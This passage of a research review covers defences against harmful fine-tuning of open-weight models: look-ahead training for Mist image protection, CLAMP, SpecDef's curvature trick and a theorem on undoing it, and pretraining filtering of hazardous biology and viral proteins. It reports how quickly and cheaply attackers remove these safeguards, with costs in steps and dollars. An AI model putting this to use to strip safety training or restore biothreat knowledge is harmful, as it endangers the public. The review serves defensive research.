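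| Long simulation | 0.743 | 0.622 | More than 20 |

Before the attack, the three models were almost equally well protected, with the short variant slightly ahead. A provider who tested only the released weights would have no reason to prefer the long simulation. After one epoch of attack, the long variant still scored 0.714, but the other two had already fallen below the threshold, so any protection the short simulation had added was gone.

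Both failed models ended well below 0.225, so Mist protected pictures less well against them than against the original Stable Diffusion. Kang and colleagues suspect that the attack also made the encoder insensitive to Mist's pixel changes, but they did not test this separately.

A repeat of the long variant with identical settings scored 0.495 after 20 epochs, compared with 0.622 in the first run. The benefit varies from run to run, though both scores are far above the threshold. The second model's score fell at every epoch, whereas the first model's had barely moved by epoch ten.

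The defender's single simulated epoch was longer than the 20-epoch attack in the main test, measured by the number of pictures presented. The simulation presented 3,602 pictures, while the real attack used only 73 paintings and so presented 1,460, counting repeats. The results therefore don't show that protection lasts 20 times as long as the simulated attack. The real attack would not catch up with the simulation until its fiftieth epoch. Kang and colleagues did continue the attack on the second model for 50 epochs, and it still scored 0.424, but they do not report longer attacks. The experiment supports the idea that a simulation should be about as long as the real attack, but gives little evidence about an attacker who trains for much longer than that.

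### Where the simulated attacks lead

Kang and colleagues also checked how well each simulation predicted the real attack by computing the cosine similarity between the simulated and real changes in the encoder's weights. The encoder has about 34 million weights, and two random vectors with that many entries would have a cosine of roughly 0.0002. The last column of the table gives the length of the simulated change as a fraction of the length of the real change after ten epochs.

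| Simulated attack | Cosine, 2 epochs | Cosine, 10 epochs | Cosine, 50 epochs | Relative length, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.249 | 0.165 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 5 steps | 0.252 | 0.168 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| One epoch | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.102 | 0.590 |

The short simulations match the attack's direction better than the long one at first, but they match it less and less as the attack continues. From the fifth epoch onwards, the long simulation matches it better. We would expect this from the horizon argument, since a few steps from the released weights show only an attack's initial direction. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when they tuned learning rates on short training runs.

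However, at ten epochs the two simulations differ modestly in direction but greatly in length. Multiplying the cosine by the relative length shows how far each one gets along the line from the released weights to the attacked ones. The one-epoch simulation covers about 12% of that distance. The five-step simulation covers about 0.7%, so a defender who uses it is in effect testing the model almost at its released weights.

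The long simulation is also an inaccurate forecast of the real attack. By the same figures, the weights it reaches are about 6% further from the real attack's position at epoch ten than the released weights are, because most of the simulated movement is perpendicular to the real attack's direction. Training at those weights still protected the model. Distance across millions of weights is a crude measure, and Kang and colleagues use the cosines only to rank the simulations. But the result suggests that a defender doesn't need to predict the attacker's exact path, and that a large disturbance in a partly correct direction may be enough.

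The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from simulating a long attack and how much from moving the weights further. PATCHER's experiment on attack length had the same ambiguity. A third variant that moved the weights equally far in a random direction would help separate the two explanations, but this experiment does not include one.

The long simulation could probably be improved further, because its simulated attacker minimised a different loss from the real one during training. When Kang and colleagues switched a one-epoch simulation to the real attacker's loss, its cosine at ten epochs rose from 0.195 to 0.258, while the short simulations hardly changed. They have not yet trained a defence this way.

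### What the longer simulation costs

The long variant makes the model worse for everyone, including people who only use it on their own pictures. Kang and colleagues passed unprotected pictures through the encoder and decoder and compared the output with that of the original model. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two outputs. A higher value, in decibels, means a closer match. The protected model reached 30.9 dB without look-ahead training, 29.8 dB with the short simulation and 25.7 dB with the long one. Look-ahead training as such therefore cost about 1 dB, and the longer horizon cost another 4.1 dB, which corresponds to roughly 2.6 times the squared error.

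Some of this difference may not be a loss of quality, because an output can differ from the original model's without being worse. When outputs were compared with the artworks themselves, the original model scored 27.2 dB and the long variant 24.7 dB, a smaller but still substantial gap.

After 20 epochs of the attack, the long variant's quality had fallen further, to 21.3 dB, whereas the model without look-ahead training had recovered to 28.4 dB. The attacker's model still spoiled most edits of protected pictures and handled ordinary pictures worse than at release. A self-destruction defence aims for this kind of damage, but here it seems to have been a side effect.

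A long simulation was also not enough by itself. When Kang and colleagues removed the part of the loss that penalises an attacked model for reproducing protected pictures too faithfully, image quality improved by only 0.3 dB, but the protection score after 20 epochs fell from 0.622 to 0.161. They did not vary the weight $\lambda$ on the attacked model's loss, so it isn't clear whether a short variant that gave up as much image quality would have lasted any longer.

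### Limits of the score and the attack

The protection score measures only how different two edits are, so a broken model can score well. In one test, Kang and colleagues dropped the loss that preserves the model's behaviour before an attack. The model could no longer reproduce ordinary pictures (PSNR 9.2 dB), yet it stayed above the removal threshold for all 20 epochs. The long variant has a milder form of this problem. After epoch 20, its edits of protected pictures lose the intended pattern and break down into shapeless texture. The edits still fail, as the artist wants, but a high score doesn't show whether the defence is working or the model is damaged. Averages also hide individual failures, and one of the 100 test pictures was never protected.

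The attack was fairly narrow. It retrained only the encoder, although the defence had also changed the decoder, and it used one learning rate and one set of paintings. Nobody adjusted it to exploit weaknesses in this defence. It still defeated the other two models within an epoch, and it differed from the simulated attacks in its pictures and its loss. But an attacker who holds the weights can try many other settings. Kang and colleagues describe the gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security", and they advise artists not to rely on it when publishing work they could not accept being edited.

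Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, try to avoid a fixed horizon altogether. Their defence, CLAMP, shapes the model so that each harmful update is smaller than the last. If every update is at most $q$ times as long as the one before, with $q$ below 1, and the first has length $d$, then the attacker can never move the weights further than

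$$d + qd + q^2d + \cdots = \frac{d}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.99$, for example, even an endless attack would cover at most 100 times the length of its first step. Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstands long attacks on image classifiers, image generators and language models. But the limit on distance holds only while the updates keep shrinking, and the attacker controls much of what determines their size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CLAMP and three other defences on image models in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, and all four became much weaker when the real attacker differed from the simulated one.

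## SpecDef and data filtering: how far relearning can be slowed

A defender can also try to slow an attack without simulating one. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measure a model's resistance by the number of training steps an attacker needs to fine-tune it for a harmful purpose while keeping its original performance. This definition leaves out attackers who have the resources to train a comparable model from scratch or to copy the model by training another on its outputs.

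Optimisation theory has formulas for how many steps a training run takes. In February 2026, the team used them to design a defence called SpecDef and proved that a knowledgeable attacker can get around it.

### Curvature and the attacker's learning rate

Suppose the harmful loss is quadratic, $h(x) = \frac{L}{2}x^2$, with curvature $L$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1 - \eta L)x$. If $\eta$ is exactly $1/L$, the attacker reaches the minimum in one step. Between $1/L$ and $2/L$, each step overshoots the minimum but still ends closer to it. Above $2/L$, each step ends further away, and training diverges. The higher the curvature, the lower the attacker must keep the learning rate to avoid divergence.

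With a single weight, this doesn't slow the attacker, because the gradient grows along with the curvature. But a model's loss curves sharply in some directions and gently in others, and the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for all of them. If the curvature is 1,000,000 in one direction and 1 in another, a learning rate of 0.000001 closes only a millionth of the remaining gap in the gentle direction at each step. Halving that gap would take about 693,000 steps.

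For smooth losses in general, gradient descent is sure to reach a point where the gradient is no longer than $\epsilon$ once the number of steps $k$ satisfies

$$k \ge \frac{\left(L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert\right)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the released weights, $\theta_*$ is a point where the loss has levelled off, and $L$ is the highest curvature anywhere. If $L$ doubles, the formula gives four times as many steps. For bowl-shaped losses, the best possible method that uses only gradients is an accelerated one. Its step count grows only with the square root of $L$, so a 10,000-fold increase in curvature means about 100 times as many steps.

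These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, but a particular attack might need far fewer. Rosati and colleagues therefore also trained some very small networks, and found that those with higher curvature took more steps.

A defender could increase two quantities in the formula, the distance to the attacker's goal and the curvature. The team doubt that increasing the distance will work, because pretrained models start close to the attacker's goal and methods that pushed the weights away have not worked. They also rule out trapping the model in a high-loss local minimum, so curvature is the remaining option.

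Booster, Antibody and BECON do the opposite and try to flatten the harmful loss around the released weights. A flat loss gives the attacker small gradients, but it also lets them use a higher learning rate. This fits BECON's tests, where a tenfold increase in the learning rate broke the defence. Rosati and colleagues think more selective flattening might give some resistance, but they found that defences that flatten the loss were even easier to defeat than those that sharpen it.

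### How long relearning takes

The team first measured how long ten existing defences last. Nine, including TAR, RepNoise and ELM (which erases a chosen topic), are methods applied to a finished Llama model with eight billion parameters. The tenth, from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), is a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on text with little hazardous biology in it.

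The attack trained each model on 1,020 of WMDP's biosecurity questions and tested it on 255 others. Training stopped when accuracy passed 60%, when the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text, or after three epochs (510 steps). The table gives the average steps, over three random seeds, needed to pass 60% at three of the five learning rates.

| Model | Accuracy before attack (%) | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
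|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 48.2 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Not reached | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | 40.8 | No result | Not reached | 126 |

At the middle rate, TAR took a little over three times as many steps as the undefended model. ELM took only three more steps, a difference that means little because the team seem to have scored the models every ten steps. At the lowest rate, TAR's accuracy was still only 30.7% after 510 steps, so a test at that rate alone would have suggested that TAR had withstood the attack. But an attacker can try several rates and keep the one that works fastest. By that measure, TAR lasts 66 steps, compared with ten for the undefended model.

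At the middle rate, TAR's advantage is 46 steps. By Casper and colleagues' estimate of training costs, those extra steps probably cost the attacker less than a dollar. The delay might matter more if training questions were scarce, but TAR failed before the attack had used half of its 1,020 questions.

TAR's lower starting score may also exaggerate how slowly it relearns. To reach 60%, the undefended model had to gain 12 percentage points, TAR 31 and ELM 40. At the middle rate, each point took about 1.7 steps for the undefended model, 2.1 for TAR and 0.6 for ELM. This comparison is crude because accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line, but it suggests that TAR spent most of its extra steps making up for its lower start. Rosati and colleagues reply that these models eventually reached the target wherever they had started. That is a good argument that the defences fail, but it doesn't show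 how much each one slows the attacker.

The target is also higher than the undefended model's score, so the attack had to teach the models something new as well as restore what a defence had removed. Some of what they learned may have been how to guess answers rather than biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and a model trained on a thousand such questions could quickly pick up this kind of habit. TAR's developers attacked it with text instead of test questions. This difference may partly explain why TAR withstood 500 steps in their tests and only 66 in this one.

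### Raising curvature without changing the outputs

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, relies on a standard way of splitting a weight matrix into three parts:

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

$U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect their input. $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which gives a new matrix $\widetilde{W}$. It then adds a second matrix $C$ that shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so that

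$$C\,\widetilde{W} = W$$

The model therefore gives the same outputs as before, apart from small rounding errors. But an attacker's training now adjusts $C$ and $\widetilde{W}$ separately, and $\widetilde{W}$ greatly magnifies small changes in $C$, so the loss has extremely high curvature in some directions. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the highest curvature that is proportional to the largest singular value. The constant in this bound depends on how well the stretched directions line up with neighbouring parts of the network.

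High enough curvature should leave the attacker without a usable learning rate. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about 0.000001, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the curvature makes training diverge at every higher rate, the attacker will either break the model or hardly change it.

In most language-model tests, the team changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. SpecDef is fast because it doesn't simulate attacks. Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds, whereas PATCHER took hours on a model less than a tenth of that size. The model's abilities hardly changed, and even with $\alpha$ set to a billion, no benchmark score moved by more than one point.

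The team then applied SpecDef with $\alpha = 10{,}000$ to the version of Llama that ELM had treated, and repeated the relearning attack. Runs at all five learning rates diverged, usually within ten steps, and accuracy stayed at around 20%. This step count isn't comparable to TAR's 66, because it measures the time until the model broke rather than the time until the attack succeeded. SpecDef worked about as well on a Llama model without any unlearning.

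SpecDef needed a higher multiplier against attacks that trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Without a defence, more than 60% of Llama's answers were harmful after 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ at a million, every run diverged within ten steps, and a classifier flagged at most 4% of the answers as harmful. LoRA attacks on gpt-oss-20b took 193 to 580 steps to reach that 60% level without a defence, and all of them diverged at $\alpha = 10{,}000$.

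SpecDef also worked on an image model that had been made to forget Van Gogh's style. An earlier defence, IMMA, let the style return within ten epochs of retraining. With SpecDef at its strongest settings, the attacked model produced only black images.

In practice, SpecDef resembles a self-destruction defence more than an anchoring one. But it makes a model collapse under any training, unlike SEAM, which is meant to do so only under harmful training. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope that later versions can tie the effect to particular kinds of data. For now, it is a serious drawback for an open-weight model, since many people download such models to adapt them. SpecDef would keep a company from accidentally weakening the safety training, but only by preventing it from fine-tuning the model at all.

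A developer would also have to choose a large enough multiplier. If it is too small, gradients grow but training stays stable, and the attack can go faster than without the defence. Rosati and colleagues intend SpecDef only for multipliers large enough to make training diverge. They tried three optimisers designed to cope with uneven curvature, and all three failed once the multiplier was high enough.

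These tests don't show whether the model would recover after the collapse, because the team ended each run when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. The SEAM team kept training to check for recovery.

### What the limit theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can restore fast training with effort that grows linearly with the size of the model. A higher multiplier doesn't help the defender much, because the attacker's effort grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier.

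The team measured the attack's extra memory use and running time on a model with 360 million parameters and SpecDef applied to every layer. At the highest multiplier, the attack increased memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That might put off someone with a single small graphics card, but it is trivial for the well-funded attacker OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss.

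The theorem applies to more than SpecDef. The proof assumes a feed-forward network with bounded inputs and with activation functions that don't amplify signals much, and it extends to common architectures under further technical assumptions. In such networks, the only way to raise curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same is to change the weight matrices, and an attacker can reverse the effect of any such change. A better-disguised or more elaborate version of SpecDef would therefore have the same weakness.

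Rosati and colleagues go further and conclude that the attack works against any defence that tries to maximise the time harmful training takes. This wider claim is less secure because it depends on their view that traps and greater distance are dead ends, which they support with other research rather than a theorem of their own. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that don't rely on slow training. SEAM, for example, is supposed to make harmful training ruin the model, however fast the attacker trains.

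The team suggest looking to conventional computer security for stronger guarantees. Their examples include hardware attestation, in which a chip checks that a machine is running approved software, and functional encryption, which lets people run approved computations on data they can't read.

Filtering the training data also seems to fall outside the theorem. If a model never learned something, the attacker has to supply the missing information, which faster optimisation can't provide.

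### Filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining

Developers usually train a model on everything and then try to suppress the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered out dangerous documents before training. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. Their stronger filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining text. A weaker version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

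The filtered and unfiltered models were each trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they did no better than chance on biosecurity questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats. They did two runs with full-parameter training and two with LoRA, each lasting about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that it was more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining can withstand.

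Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text helps explain why the filtered models resisted relearning. It left their scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. TAR-Bio-v2 had also regained much of its biosecurity knowledge from harmless text, but the filtered models seem never to have had such knowledge.

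Filtering did best in the relearning comparison too, but by a much smaller margin. At the middle learning rate, the Deep Ignorance model reached only 47.6% after all 510 steps. At the highest rate, however, it passed 60% after 126 steps, before the attack had gone through its 1,020 questions once. That was about twice as long as TAR lasted, but far short of 10,000 steps.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The 10,000-step attack used scientific papers, while the shorter attack used questions from the same collection as the test. O'Brien and colleagues had also removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, so a model could gain less in their tests by learning shortcuts. A figure such as 10,000 steps therefore applies to a particular attack and test, and is little help in predicting how long the model would last under another.

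The relearning comparison also lacks a fair baseline for the filtered model. That model differs from Llama in architecture and training data, and Rosati and colleagues note that the unfiltered version failed to learn at the lower rates too. Some of the filtered model's slowness may therefore come from the underlying model rather than the filter. Results vary between filters, and in the DETER experiments an attacker needed only about 0.1 million tokens to undo filtering when it was the only defence.

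Even when filtering withstands fine-tuning, the model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. Filtering is also best suited to harms that depend on specialist knowledge. It would do little about harassment or fraud, for example, because a model trained without any text relevant to them would not be useful.

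### Protein models

Developers of biological AI models often rely on filtering training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) noted that it was unclear whether this would stop a determined attacker who fine-tuned the model. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data that had been left out, which improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

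Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved this problem by training both versions themselves. They used the ESM-2 design, a family of models that learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

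The filter mainly affected what the models learned about viral proteins. One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family, the retroviruses, so the filter's effect was less even than these averages suggest.

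The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows how much computation this took for the group of viral proteins that the models were slowest to learn. The costs are based on a price of $4 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip.

| Parameters | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Below 0.04 | Below $0.15 |
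| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Even the largest model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what it had seen in pretraining. At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning closed a gap of about 0.4 in the model's loss on viral proteins while raising its loss on other proteins by less than 0.03.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The paper itself more bluntly calls it "not durable" against an attacker with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

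Attack costs rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think they could become a real obstacle to attacking much larger models. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. The largest model also needs 4.1 times as much computation per token as the next largest, which could account for the entire cost difference between the two. Larger models may therefore cost more to attack mainly because training them on anything costs more.

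Maiwald and colleagues also priced one of the 10,000-step runs at current rates, and estimate that an attacker could reverse the filtering in Deep Ignorance for less than $100. Like the figures for protein models, this estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data. That cost is low for proteins because most of the sequences are public, but it could be much higher in fields where the important data is secret or exists only in a few laboratories.

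The experiments give some support for restricting access to such data. When the team removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those groups, and training on other viruses did not make up for the loss. An attacker without the missing data would then have to obtain or produce it, even if the fine-tuning itself took little compute.
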